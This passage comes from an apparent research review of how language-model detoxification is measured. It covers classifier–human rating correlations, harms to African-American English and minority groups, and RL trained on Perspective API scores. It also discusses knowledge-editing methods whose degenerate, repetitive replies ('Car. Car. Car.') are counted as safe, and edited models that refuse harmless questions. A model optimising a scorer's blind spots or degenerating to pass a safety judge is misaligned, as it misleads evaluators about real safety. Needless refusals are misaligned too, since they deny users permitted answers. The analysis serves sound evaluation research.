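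With 300 texts per setting, chance could account for some of these differences. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives a formula for the confidence interval of a rank correlation. By that formula, the 95% interval for Perspective API's correlation is 0.39 to 0.58 on the unmodified model and 0.19 to 0.40 after data filtering at 0.05. A fall this large would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.01). Its fall under BERT rejection is borderline (p is about 0.05), and neither change in BERT's correlation is distinguishable from zero.

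Overfitting, however, predicts a difference between the two classifiers, and that difference is much less certain. Under data filtering, Perspective API's correlation fell by more than BERT's, but the extra fall is only about 1.2 standard errors if the two classifiers' sampling errors are independent. These errors are probably correlated because both classifiers scored the same texts, which would make the result somewhat stronger but still not conclusive. The evidence for overfitting is therefore weak, and one setting contradicts it.

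A narrower range of scores also lowers a correlation, but it cannot explain why Perspective API's correlation fell. The DeepMind team kept the range of Perspective API scores about the same by drawing the same shares from each score band in nearly every setting. This sampling did not fix the range of BERT's scores. BERT rejection removes texts with high BERT scores, so the narrower range should have lowered BERT's correlation most in that setting, but that correlation was the highest in the table.

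**Base rates.** When an outcome is a simple yes or no, the correlation also shrinks as one answer becomes rare. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the relation as

r = (M₁ − M₀) · √(p(1 − p)) / σ

Here p is the share of toxic texts, M₁ and M₀ are the classifier's average scores for toxic and harmless texts, and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. If the two averages and the spread within each group stay the same, r² / (1 − r²) is proportional to p(1 − p).

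If rarer toxic text alone explained the fall in Perspective API's correlation from 0.49 to 0.30, p(1 − p) would have to drop to 31% of its earlier value, as it would if the toxic share of the rated texts fell from 20% to about 5%. The same drop would have lowered BERT's correlation from 0.59 to 0.38, but the actual figure was 0.54. For BERT rejection, the same calculation predicts 0.44 for BERT, but the actual figure was 0.62. The formula is for yes-or-no outcomes and ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for averaged ratings and rank correlations. Still, the mismatch is too large for rarer toxic text to be the whole explanation.

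The best explanation is that Welbl and colleagues picked the texts by Perspective API's scores. About 30% of each sample had to score above 0.5, however rarely the model produced such texts. Once a method has removed most of the toxic output, the texts that still score above 0.5 are mainly Perspective API's false positives. The sampling procedure then collects these mistakes from a very large pool of outputs for the raters to judge. It does not select for BERT's mistakes in the same way.

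An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the classifier flags 90 of 300 texts, scoring them above 0.5, both before and after detoxification. Before detoxification, people call 50 of the 90 flagged texts and 20 of the other 210 toxic, so the correlation between being flagged and being toxic is 0.50. Afterward, they call 20 of the 90 and 10 of the 210 toxic, and the correlation falls to 0.27, although the classifier has not changed and nothing has exploited its errors.

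If this account is right, Perspective API's correlation should fall whichever classifier did the filtering. The account also fits two otherwise puzzling results. With all three methods combined, the team found only 3 texts for the top band instead of the usual number of about 45, so the sample contained few of Perspective API's worst mistakes, and the correlation was 0.49 again. By Perspective API's measure on toxic prompts, PPLM alone left the most toxic text of any method, and its top band probably still held many truly toxic texts. The account does not explain why both correlations fell with the loosest data filter, and it assumes that the team calculated the correlations without the weights that correct for over-sampling.

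If this explanation is right, the low correlations reflect the same false positives already counted in the top band, so they are not separate evidence that the classifier became unreliable. A random sample, or one balanced on both classifiers' scores, would have been a fairer test of overfitting.

The correlations within each band also show that the problem is confined to high scores. For toxic prompts, Perspective API's correlation with human ratings in the top band fell from 0.65 to 0.13 when the team filtered the data at 0.05. In the lowest band it rose from 0.32 to 0.59. For non-toxic prompts, the top band had no useful correlation even before detoxification (−0.11), while the correlation in the lowest band rose from 0.28 to 0.38. Each figure is based on a few dozen texts, so the exact values mean little. But they give no sign that Perspective API became less accurate on low-scoring texts,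 as it would have if detoxification had shifted the model toward toxic text that the classifier misses.

### Costs for minority groups and dialects

A toxicity score doesn't measure whether detoxification harms a model in other ways. Welbl and colleagues measured one such harm using the model's loss, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that come next in a text. A higher loss means worse prediction. After filtering at 0.05, the loss rose by 0.17 on documents with toxicity scores below 0.1 and by 0.9 on documents with scores of 0.5 or more. A rise of 0.9 means the model gives the correct next token, on average, about 41% of the probability it gave before.

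Filtering is partly meant to make a model worse at predicting toxic text, but it also made the model worse at other tasks. The filtered model predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of whether a model can use distant context to predict a word, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%. The PPLM classifier built on it was also slightly worse at detecting toxicity, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.73. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) also reports that models trained on filtered versions of C4 and the Pile, another large corpus, generated less toxic text but were worse at identifying it.

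Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unmodified model had almost the same loss for men and women (3.412 and 3.414), but filtering raised it more for women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Filtering also hurt prediction of tweets in African-American English more than tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for the varieties associated with white speakers. The unmodified model already had a higher loss on African-American English (5.53 against 4.77), which made up only 0.07% of C4's documents. The filter probably made this disadvantage worse because Perspective API scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with only 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets.

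Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, had found the same pattern a few months earlier with a different model and other methods. They detoxified GPT-2 in four ways: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, rejection sampling from ten candidates, and GeDi, which uses a second, smaller language model to guide the choice of words. All four methods used data from Civil Comments. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on non-toxic tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority groups.

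The gap between dialects grew with the strength of detoxification. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on African-American English than on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times higher under the strongest GeDi setting. The tweets came in pairs with the same meaning in both dialects, so subject matter cannot explain the result. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the general rise in perplexity probably comes from the move from news comments to Twitter.

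The DeepMind researchers attribute the unequal damage to the labels used to train the classifier. Crowd workers who do not know African-American English often mislabel it as toxic. Many genuinely toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear disproportionately often in toxic examples. A classifier trained on these labels treats the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity, and any detoxification method that relies on the classifier steers the language model away from both.

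Xu and colleagues' raters noticed a loss of quality after detoxification, but DeepMind's raters saw little. Xu and colleagues showed crowd workers continuations from GPT-2 and a detoxified version side by side, for 50 prompts in each dialect. The workers found every detoxified version less toxic, but all except the one with further training were also less fluent. Quality was worse on African-American English prompts, and the largest drop was in staying on topic. In the DeepMind study, raters found the detoxified models' text about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as the unmodified model's, with differences of at most 4%. However, they judged one continuation at a time, and their quality ratings were for the benchmark's web prompts. Side-by-side comparison is more sensitive to small differences, but Welbl and colleagues object that it can exaggerate minor changes between texts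 that are already harmless.

Loss can also hide damage of this kind, as Welbl and colleagues prove for rejection sampling. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes a document x of n tokens. The filter accepts x with probability c(x), which is never below some small number ε, and Z is the average acceptance rate. The filtered system then writes x with probability

Q(x) = P(x) · c(x) / Z

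Since Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, Q(x) is at least ε · P(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by n shows that the loss per token can rise by at most −ln(ε) / n. Suppose a filter rejects all but one in a hundred million texts about women actors. The loss per token on a 500-token document then rises by at most 18.4 / 500, or about 0.04, even though the system almost never writes such a text. Bias can therefore be present even when the gap in loss is small, though a large gap is still a sign of it.

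Later audits suggest that filters still affect the same groups most. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they described. These reduced harmful content but also left vulnerable groups more under-represented in the data. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four data filters and three guardrails (models that block unsafe prompts or outputs) on web sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin. One guardrail, Llama-Guard, flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of sexual words flagged 76.8% and 48.5%, respectively.

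Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. These percentages probably exaggerate the error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues over-sampled sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also asked the annotators whether a text should be removed, not whether it was toxic. The bias also varied across systems, and a list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

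The DeepMind team also checked whether detoxification worked equally well for both dialects. They used tweets as prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API, then had people rate 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. The average human ratings below have their standard errors in brackets.

| Model and prompt dialect | Probability of Toxicity (Perspective API) | Average human toxicity |
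|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, African-American English | 0.72 | 0.11 (0.04) |
| Unmodified, White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Data filtered at 0.05, African-American English | 0.22 | 0.02 (0.03) |
| Data filtered at 0.05, White-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 (0.04) |

Toxicity falls in both columns. Given the standard errors, the fall in human ratings for either dialect alone could be due to chance, but the two falls together are about 2.2 standard errors from zero. By Perspective API's scores, prompts in African-American English led to more toxic continuations than prompts in the other dialect, both before and after filtering, but the average human ratings for the two dialects were about equal. Welbl and colleagues take this disagreement as a warning against relying on automatic evaluation alone.

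There are too few human ratings to show that the classifier's gap is false. Probability of Toxicity depends on the highest-scoring of 25 continuations, which magnifies small differences. If the continuations were independent, values of 0.22 and 0.14 would mean that about 1.0% and 0.6% of single continuations scored above 0.5. That gap of 0.4 percentage points is far smaller than the 5-point standard error of the human comparison after filtering. Even the gap before filtering, about 1.5 points by the same calculation, would have been too small to detect with 100 texts per dialect. Perspective API is known to over-score African-American English, so a false gap is plausible, but establishing it would take thousands of ratings.

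## Reinforcement learning with the toxicity score as the reward

Reinforcement learning changes the language model in many small steps, in whatever direction lowers the toxicity score, while a filter or rejection step can only choose among existing texts. It has produced some of the lowest toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, and several of the studies reporting them used Perspective API both as the reward and to measure the results.

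### How the reward changes the model

*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) describes a typical procedure. GPT-2 receives a prompt from RealToxicityPrompts and samples a continuation of up to 20 tokens. A toxicity classifier scores the continuation, which earns a positive reward if it is harmless and a negative one if it is toxic. The program compares this reward with the reward for the continuation GPT-2 writes when it always picks the most likely next token. It then updates the model's weights to make the sampled tokens more likely in that context if their reward was higher, or less likely if it was lower. The updated model writes the next batch. The update rule, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), keeps each step small because its training objective stops improving once a token's probability has moved more than about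 10%.

With no other constraint, the model could drift into any text that scores well. Faal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward. If r(y) is the classifier's reward for a text y, p(y) its probability under the model in training and p₀(y) its probability under the original model, the full reward is

R(y) = r(y) − β · ln[p(y) / p₀(y)]

With β at 0.1, a text that has become four times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, of its reward. Faal and colleagues started β at 0.1 and adjusted it during training to keep the average logarithm near 18. For a 20-token text, a logarithm of 18 makes a typical token about 2.5 times as likely as under the original model.

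Without the penalty, GPT-2 began to repeat fragments such as "cour cour cour". People wouldn't call that toxic either, so this is a loss of quality rather than an overstated fall in toxicity. The penalty prevents it because the original model almost never writes such strings. It protects much less against fluent insults that the classifier misses, because the original model readily writes fluent insults.

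The average of R is highest when p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β), so a reward favors toxic text that the classifier misses more strongly than a filter does. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the toxicity score and β is 0.1. The classifier gives one insult a score of 0.90, misses a second insult and gives it 0.02, and gives a harmless sentence about gay people 0.12. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes the first insult and leaves the relative probabilities of the other two texts unchanged. At the maximum of R, the probability of the missed insult has grown by a factor of about 6,600 relative to the caught one, and by a factor of 2.7 relative to the harmless sentence. Training usually stops short of the maximum, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

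The amount of drift also differs greatly. If 902 of every 1,000 texts pass a filter and the system redraws the rest, the average of ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] is 0.10. Returning the best of four candidates raises it to at most 0.64. Faal and colleagues aimed for 18. Much of that drift may make the text less toxic, but it leaves far more room for changes that lower the classifier's score without reducing toxicity.

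Some newer algorithms keep pushing a model toward higher scores even when every score is already good. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains a model to rewrite toxic sentences with GRPO, which has the model write several versions of each sentence. The reward combines closeness to the original meaning with a BERT classifier's probability that the version is non-toxic. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Three versions with rewards of 0.990, 0.992 and 0.994 therefore get the same normalised rewards (−1.2, 0 and 1.2) as three with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Near the top of the scale, such small differences may only reflect the classifier's errors.

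### Perspective API as reward and measure

Three studies trained GPT-2 Large on Perspective API's scores and then reported scores from the same API: *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024). All three used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. *Quark* and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* trained on 85,000 of them and tested on the same 10,000 non-toxic ones.

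| Study | Measure | GPT-2 Large | After training | Did people rate toxicity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Probability of Toxicity, 25 continuations | 0.520 | 0.035 | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Highest score of 4 continuations, averaged over prompts | 0.192 | 0.081 | No |
| Cao and colleagues | Probability of Toxicity, 25 continuations | 0.520 | 0.007 | No |

Quark, by Lu and colleagues, does not use PPO. The model writes continuations, Perspective API scores them, and the program sorts them by score into five equal-sized groups. The program puts a marker for the group in front of each text and trains the model to predict the text from the marker, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The model then writes new texts after the marker for the best group, and these join the pool for the next round. Users of the finished model always supply the best group's marker.

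Lu and colleagues also ran the only human check of toxicity in the three studies. Raters saw two continuations of the same prompt, one from Quark and one from another system, and chose the one that was "less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable", or neither. There were 1,200 comparisons, or about 100 for each pair of systems on each of two prompt sets, and three people rated each one. The table gives the results for RealToxicityPrompts. DAPT is GPT-2 with further training on non-toxic web text, and DExperts steers GPT-2 toward one extra language model and away from another.

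| System compared with Quark | Its Probability of Toxicity (Quark: 0.035) | Quark less toxic | Other system less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 21% | 7% |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 20% | 8% |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 12% | 12% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 14% | 10% |
| PPO | 0.044 | 12% | 12% |

Raters judged GPT-2 to be less toxic after Quark training. A rough estimate from their judgments gives a larger fall in toxicity than Perspective API's scores do in percentage points, but a smaller one in proportion. If the 25 continuations of a prompt were independent, Perspective API's Probabilities of Toxicity of 0.520 and 0.035 would mean that it flagged about 2.9% of single continuations before training and 0.14% after, a fall of 2.8 percentage points, or 95%. Suppose that raters preferred one text only when the other was toxic. They preferred Quark's text in 21% of comparisons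 and GPT-2's in 7%, so toxicity would have fallen by 14 points. At least 21% of GPT-2's texts would have been toxic, so the fall would be at most two-thirds of the original level. The estimate is rough because a rater can prefer the milder of two harmless texts, which would inflate both percentages.

Nearly all of Quark's texts had passed Perspective API, so the 7% are mostly cases where people found a text that had passed ruder than GPT-2's. Some may come from toxicity that Perspective API misses, and others from chance or taste. Lu and colleagues did not report examining these cases further.

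The comparison with DAPT is the best hint of overfitting in the study. Perspective API scored DAPT's output as much more toxic than Quark's. If raters' preferences had matched the scores, Quark would have led by about 8 points, but raters split evenly. The standard error of that margin is about 5 points, so chance could explain the tie. On story prompts from a second dataset, WritingPrompts, Quark led DAPT by 16% to 10%, about the margin expected from the scores. Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every other system on both prompt sets, but this leaves out the ties with DAPT and PPO.

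In one of their side experiments, the toxicity score improved but the text got worse. When they trained only on the best-scoring band, Probability of Toxicity dropped from 0.035 to 0.014, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct word pairs fell from about 0.8 to 0.43. They suspect the model overfit to the texts in that band. Removing the drift penalty only changed Probability of Toxicity from 0.035 to 0.031 and perplexity from 12.7 to 13.3. Quark's ordinary training on texts from all five bands may already keep the model close to normal language.

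Wu and colleagues compared two rewards. The first is 1 minus the Perspective API score of the whole text. The second rewards each sentence with the score before it minus the score after it. If the score is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.50 after the third, the second sentence gets −0.55 and the third gets 0.10. These rewards add up to a constant minus the final score, so both versions have the same objective, and the second mainly gives the model earlier feedback on where it went wrong. The average highest score was 0.081 with the per-sentence reward and 0.130 with the whole-text reward. The per-sentence reward may also leave a loophole, since the third sentence in the example is rewarded merely for diluting an insult.

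The abstract of that study cites both automatic and human evaluation, but the human ratings cover only its other task, question answering. Wu and colleagues also note that Perspective API was not trained on GPT-2's output, so its accuracy on the trained model's text has to be extrapolated. The size of any overstatement of the detoxification gain is unknown.

It is also unknown whether people would confirm the largest reported fall, from 0.520 to 0.007, because the raters Cao and colleagues hired judged summaries, not toxicity. Their method, RELC, adds a second source of reward from a critic, either GPT-3.5 or the model in training itself, which marks the toxic passages in each output. The combined reward also reduced toxicity scores for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its Probability of Toxicity was 0.037, compared with 0.125 for PPO on Perspective API's score alone and 0.309 for Llama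 2 with a detoxification instruction and one example.

Cao and colleagues mention in passing that Perspective API's scores improved faster when the critic's marks were the only reward than when Perspective API itself supplied the reward. This result bears more directly on overfitting, because it shows that a model can score well on Perspective API without direct training on it. The critic may not have been fully independent of Perspective API, however, because the method can include Perspective API's score in the critic's input.

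### Baselines from another year and another classifier

PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and DAPT were never trained on Perspective API's scores of their own output, but all three studies judge at least some of them by those scores. This gives a model trained with the scores as its reward an advantage that is not evidence of how people would rank the systems. GeDi's Probability of Toxicity was six times Quark's, and DExperts' was nearly four times Quark's, yet DExperts came within 4 points of Quark when human raters judged them.

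Many of the baseline figures are also older than the results beside them. Lu and colleagues queried Perspective API between January and May 2022, but took every baseline except PPO from the 2021 paper on DExperts, including the 0.520 for unmodified GPT-2. Cao and colleagues reused these figures in 2024. Jigsaw often retrains the classifier, as Pozzobon and colleagues point out, so the scores from before and after training may come from different versions.

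The old figures are still in use. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) gives GPT-2 Large a Probability of Toxicity of 0.254, DAPT 0.360 and PPLM 0.518, so two detoxification methods appear more toxic than the model they were meant to detoxify. The DAPT and PPLM figures match those in *Quark* to three decimal places, but the GPT-2 figure does not, so the paper probably measured GPT-2 again and copied the other results. Starting from 0.254, Quark's 0.035 would be an 86% reduction instead of 93%. This kind of overstatement is unrelated to blind spots, and scoring all the systems in a single run would remove it.

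### A separate reward model

Faal and colleagues trained their own reward model, a BERT classifier, on the 1.8 million Civil Comments and used Perspective API only for scoring. They also trained the classifier to recognise types of abuse and mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation, to keep it from treating a group's name as a sign of toxicity. This extra training raised its recall on toxic comments from 0.71 to 0.90.

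The test used the smallest GPT-2 model, with 20 continuations for each of 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts. Probability of Toxicity fell 94% on toxic prompts, from 0.700 to 0.040, and 98% on non-toxic ones, from 0.234 to 0.005. It also fell from 0.447 to 0.018 on Wikipedia sentence openings about African Americans, and from 0.375 to 0.034 on those about Asian Americans. Perplexity stayed close to GPT-2's for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 on religious prompts.

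These reductions are about as large as those Lu's and Cao's teams got by training on the scoring classifier itself. If most of their gains had come from errors specific to Perspective API, a model trained against a different classifier should have done clearly worse on Perspective API. The comparison is loose, since the models, prompts and baselines differ. It also cannot rule out that both classifiers miss the same kinds of toxicity, because annotators labelled Civil Comments under Perspective API's guidelines. Faal and colleagues reported no human ratings, so the size of any overstatement is unknown here too.

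### The Hugging Face tutorial

Many programmers know the method from Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a tutorial for its reinforcement learning library, TRL. The reward comes from a hate-speech classifier released by Facebook and built on the Dynabench dataset. The tutorial's developers trained three open models on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They then gave each model 400 toxic comments from another dataset and scored the 30 tokens it generated next.

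| Model | Mean score before | Mean score after | Reduction | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 29% | 2.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 51% | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 11% | 0.9 |

The last column treats the two sets of outputs as independent samples. Under that assumption, the result for GPT-J, the largest model, could easily be due to chance.

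The tutorial's toxicity scores appear to have come from a different classifier than the one that supplied the reward. The tutorial attributes the scores to the toxicity metric in Hugging Face's evaluation library but does not name the classifier. Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* lists the Dynabench classifier used for the reward as the default, so a reader would naturally assume that it also produced the scores. However, a script by younesbelkada, who appears to have published the detoxified models, loads a modified copy of the metric with a different classifier. The script, *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* (2023), matches the tutorial's dataset, sample size and output length. DaNLP's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection* explains that this classifier detects offensive text in Danish. The default label in Hugging Face's code for the metric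 is "offensive", which fits the Danish classifier.

If this script produced the table, the scoring classifier was held out from training, but it was built for Danish rather than English. In the measurement card's English examples, it gives "he is a douchebag" a score of 0.0203 and "she went to the library" 0.0176, while the Dynabench classifier gives them 0.8564 and 0.0002. The large fall for GPT-Neo 2.7B means that its text changed, but a Danish classifier's scores are poor evidence that the text became less toxic. If the default classifier produced the table instead, the model was scored by the same classifier that supplied its reward. The tutorial reports no human ratings that could settle whether toxicity fell.

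An online course exercise built on the same library clearly uses the Dynabench classifier both to reward a conversation-summarising model during training and to compute its average toxicity before and after. The conversations contain little toxic text, so training can mainly change the scores of summaries that were already harmless.

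## Steered and edited models checked by a second classifier or a reader

Most of the reinforcement learning studies report toxicity scores from a single classifier, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain would remain if another classifier scored the same text. In *Mix and Match*, a study of steering, Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) scored their outputs with both the classifier that had guided generation and an outside scorer, because they considered high accuracy on the guiding classifier "natural". Their tasks were sentiment, formality and bias in how stories portray characters, not toxicity, so the results show how large the gap between two scorers can become, but not how large it is in detoxification.

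### Guiding and outside scores in Mix and Match

Mix and Match changes a sentence one word at a time. The program masks a random word, BERT suggests a replacement, and the program accepts or rejects it by comparing the "energy" of the two sentences, a total penalty that is lower for better ones:

E(x) = E_fluency(x) + α · E_target(x) + β · E_distance(x)

BERT supplies the fluency term, and the distance term counts the words that differ from the source sentence. The target term is −log p, where p is the guiding classifier's probability for the desired class. After many passes, the chance of ending on a sentence is proportional to e^(−E(x)), so the classifier contributes a factor of p^α. Mireshghallah and colleagues set the weight α to 100 when they changed the sentiment of Yelp reviews. At that setting, a sentence with p = 0.99 is about 14,000 times as likely as an otherwise equal sentence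 with p = 0.90. The method therefore optimizes very strongly for its classifier's score, and only the fluency and distance terms constrain it.

The table shows the share of outputs that each scorer assigned to the desired class, with text from other sources for comparison. In the bias task, which replaces passive verbs such as "wish" with active ones such as "pursue" (or the reverse), the outside scorer is a word list. The outside figures for formality are averages of the formal-to-informal and informal-to-formal results.

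| Task | Source of the text | Guiding classifier | Outside scorer | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing sentiment | Mix and Match | 97.5% | 90.0% | 7.5 |
| Changing sentiment | UNMT, an earlier system | 84.9% | 80.2% | 4.7 |
| Changing sentiment | People | 83.7% | 85.6% | −1.9 |
| Changing formality | Mix and Match | 91.2% | 59.9% | 31.3 |
| Changing formality | People | 83.0% | 54.7% | 28.3 |
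| Reducing bias | Mix and Match | 96.5% | 69.0% | 27.5 |
| Reducing bias | PowerTransformer, an earlier system | 64.8% | 69.2% | −4.3 |
| Continuing a prompt with a given sentiment (12 tokens) | Mix and Match | 94.3% | 65.1% | 29.2 |
| Continuing a prompt with a given sentiment (12 tokens) | PPLM | 71.7% | 58.0% | 13.7 |

Part of each gap is ordinary disagreement between two scorers. The size of this part can be measured on the comparison texts, because the guiding classifier had no influence on them. For formality, it is nearly the whole gap. The outside classifier labelled only 9% of the human-written formal sentences as formal, so the gap is 28 points even for human text. Mix and Match's gap is 31 points, so ordinary disagreement explains all but 3 of them.

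For prompted sentiment, disagreement between the scorers accounts for about half of the gap. Mix and Match's gap exceeds PPLM's by 12 to 16 points across the three output lengths that Mireshghallah and colleagues tested (12, 20 and 50 tokens). Mix and Match beats PPLM by 20 to 23 points on the guiding classifier but by 7 or 8 on the outside one. A reader with only the guiding classifier's figures would correctly pick Mix and Match as the better method but overestimate its lead about threefold.

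Even the outside classifier's figure may be too high. Both sentiment classifiers were BERT models trained on Yelp reviews, so they probably share errors. Some outputs are also hard to call positive or negative, such as "the lake was not supposed to be navigable under any circumstances", a sample sentence with a negative target. Mireshghallah and colleagues asked crowd workers which system's continuations were more fluent, but not whether the sentiment was right.

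In the bias task, each scorer passed more sentences when it guided the rewriting than when the other did. When the classifier was the guide, 96.5% of sentences passed the classifier and 69.0% passed the word list. When the word list was the guide, 86.0% passed the word list and only 23.1% passed the classifier. With both as guides, about 90% passed each. There was no outside scorer to confirm this last result, which looks like the best of the three.

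### DExperts and its human raters

DExperts, one of the baselines in the *Quark* study, steers without any classifier. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, trained one small language model on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert). At each step, the method adjusts the probability P(w) that the main model gives to a word w:

new P(w) ∝ P(w) · [P⁺(w) / P⁻(w)]^α

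Here P⁺ is the expert's probability, P⁻ is the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the main model gives an insult and a neutral word a probability of 0.10 each. The expert gives the insult 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.08, while both give the neutral word 0.05. With α at 2, the value Liu and colleagues used, steering makes the insult one-sixteenth as likely as the neutral word.

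Human annotators, not Perspective API, labelled the training comments. Liu and colleagues took comments from a public Jigsaw competition and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it toxic, and as non-toxic if none had. This gave about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. One baseline, DAPT, was trained further on the 2% of web documents that Perspective API scored as least toxic. DExperts still did much better than DAPT by Perspective API's scores, so selecting training text with the scorer did not put DAPT ahead.

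Perspective API was not fully held out from DExperts either, because Liu and colleagues chose α after plotting toxicity against fluency for values from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 prompts. The choice probably matters little, since the curve is smooth and they also weighed fluency. The result doesn't seem to depend on one configuration. The smallest expert and anti-expert gave a slightly lower Probability of Toxicity than the largest (0.118 against 0.128), and the large pair also cut it from 0.515 to 0.111 for GPT-3 Ada, a model they were not built on. Training on about 650 comments was enough to roughly match GeDi, the strongest earlier method in the study.

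Liu and colleagues distrusted automatic toxicity scores because classifiers are biased against minority groups and dialects, so they ran a human comparison on 120 non-toxic prompts. For each prompt, they paired two continuations from DExperts with two from each of four other systems (GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi), which made 960 pairs. Three crowd workers judged which continuation in each pair was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more on topic, or rated the two as equal.

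Raters judged DExperts less toxic more often than each of the other four systems. Its margin over GPT-2 was 10 percentage points, and the two were equally fluent. Each comparison used 240 pairs. If raters saw a difference in a third of them, the standard error of that margin is about 4 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is good evidence that the improvement was real, but it is of little use for estimating the size. The calculation used above for Quark gives a fall of about 81% in the share of single continuations that Perspective API flagged. A 10-point margin in preferences cannot be converted into a comparable percentage, because raters did not label each text as toxic or harmless.

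### Edited models that repeat one word

The raters for DExperts and *Quark* also judged fluency. Studies of knowledge editing, which changes a small part of a model's weights to alter a particular behaviour, show what can happen when an evaluation counts only unsafe outputs. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique to unsafe answers with a method called DINM, which needs a single example: an attack prompt, an unsafe reply and a safe reply.

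DINM first runs both replies through the model and finds the layer where the internal states differ most. It then adjusts one weight matrix in that layer, over several steps, to make the safe reply more likely after the attack. A penalty discourages changes in how the model answers an unrelated, harmless question. GPT-4 writes the safe reply in advance, typically an apology followed by a reason for refusing, so the edit uses no classifier's score.

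Wang and colleagues counted a defence as successful if a safety classifier, about 97% accurate by their measurement, labelled the edited model's reply as safe. On attacks other than the one used in the edit, the average defence success rate of Mistral-7B, an open model, rose from 47% to 97%. A separate fluency score, based on short word sequences in the replies to attacks, fell from 5.34 to 4.58. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that models edited with DINM often repeated sentences, but the success rate ignored fluency, so such replies could still count as successful defences. They also found that edited models refused some harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court.

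*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* measured how often this happens. The researchers edited six open models with DINM and with FT-M, a simpler method that fine-tunes on attacks paired with safe replies, without searching for a toxic layer. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the replies were safe. The classifier from Wang's team could not judge them because it was trained only on English and the study covered nine languages. Two other commercial models often declined to judge harmful text.

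Some edited models answered attacks with a string such as "Car. Car. Car. Car", and the judge counted it as safe. The paper calls this pseudo-detoxification. To count such replies, the researchers wrote a detector that splits a reply into tokens and looks for three patterns:

- a single token that makes up most of the reply
- short sequences of tokens that recur throughout it
- a loop of nearly identical tokens at the end

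The detector flags only extreme repetition, so its counts are a lower limit on broken text.

In a test on 50 attacks, with a learning rate of 0.0005 and ten editing steps, DINM removed almost all unsafe replies. But after the edit, Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing except repetition. Of the six models, only Qwen2-7B gave safe replies without noticeable degeneration, but it also degenerated under FT-M.

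The researchers tried five learning rates for the edit, from 0.00001 to 0.001, with 1 to 15 steps each. Higher rates and more steps generally left fewer unsafe replies but more repetitive ones. With Mistral-7B, the highest rates eliminated nearly all unsafe replies but made the output highly repetitive. At lower rates, the number of unsafe replies fell gradually and levelled off above zero, while repetition grew.

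Like the fragments that GPT-2 repeated when trained without a drift penalty, these replies would not strike people as toxic or unsafe, so the measured fall in unsafe replies is correct. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model has learned to refuse harmful requests, since a model that printed nothing would get the same perfect score.

For the same reason, the study's human check cannot show whether the gains are overstated. Two annotators labelled Qwen2-7B's replies in English and Chinese as safe or unsafe, and agreed with the judge on 95% to 98% of them. The researchers chose Qwen2-7B because it degenerated least. They asked the annotators only about safety, so agreement would probably have been just as high on a model that had degenerated completely.

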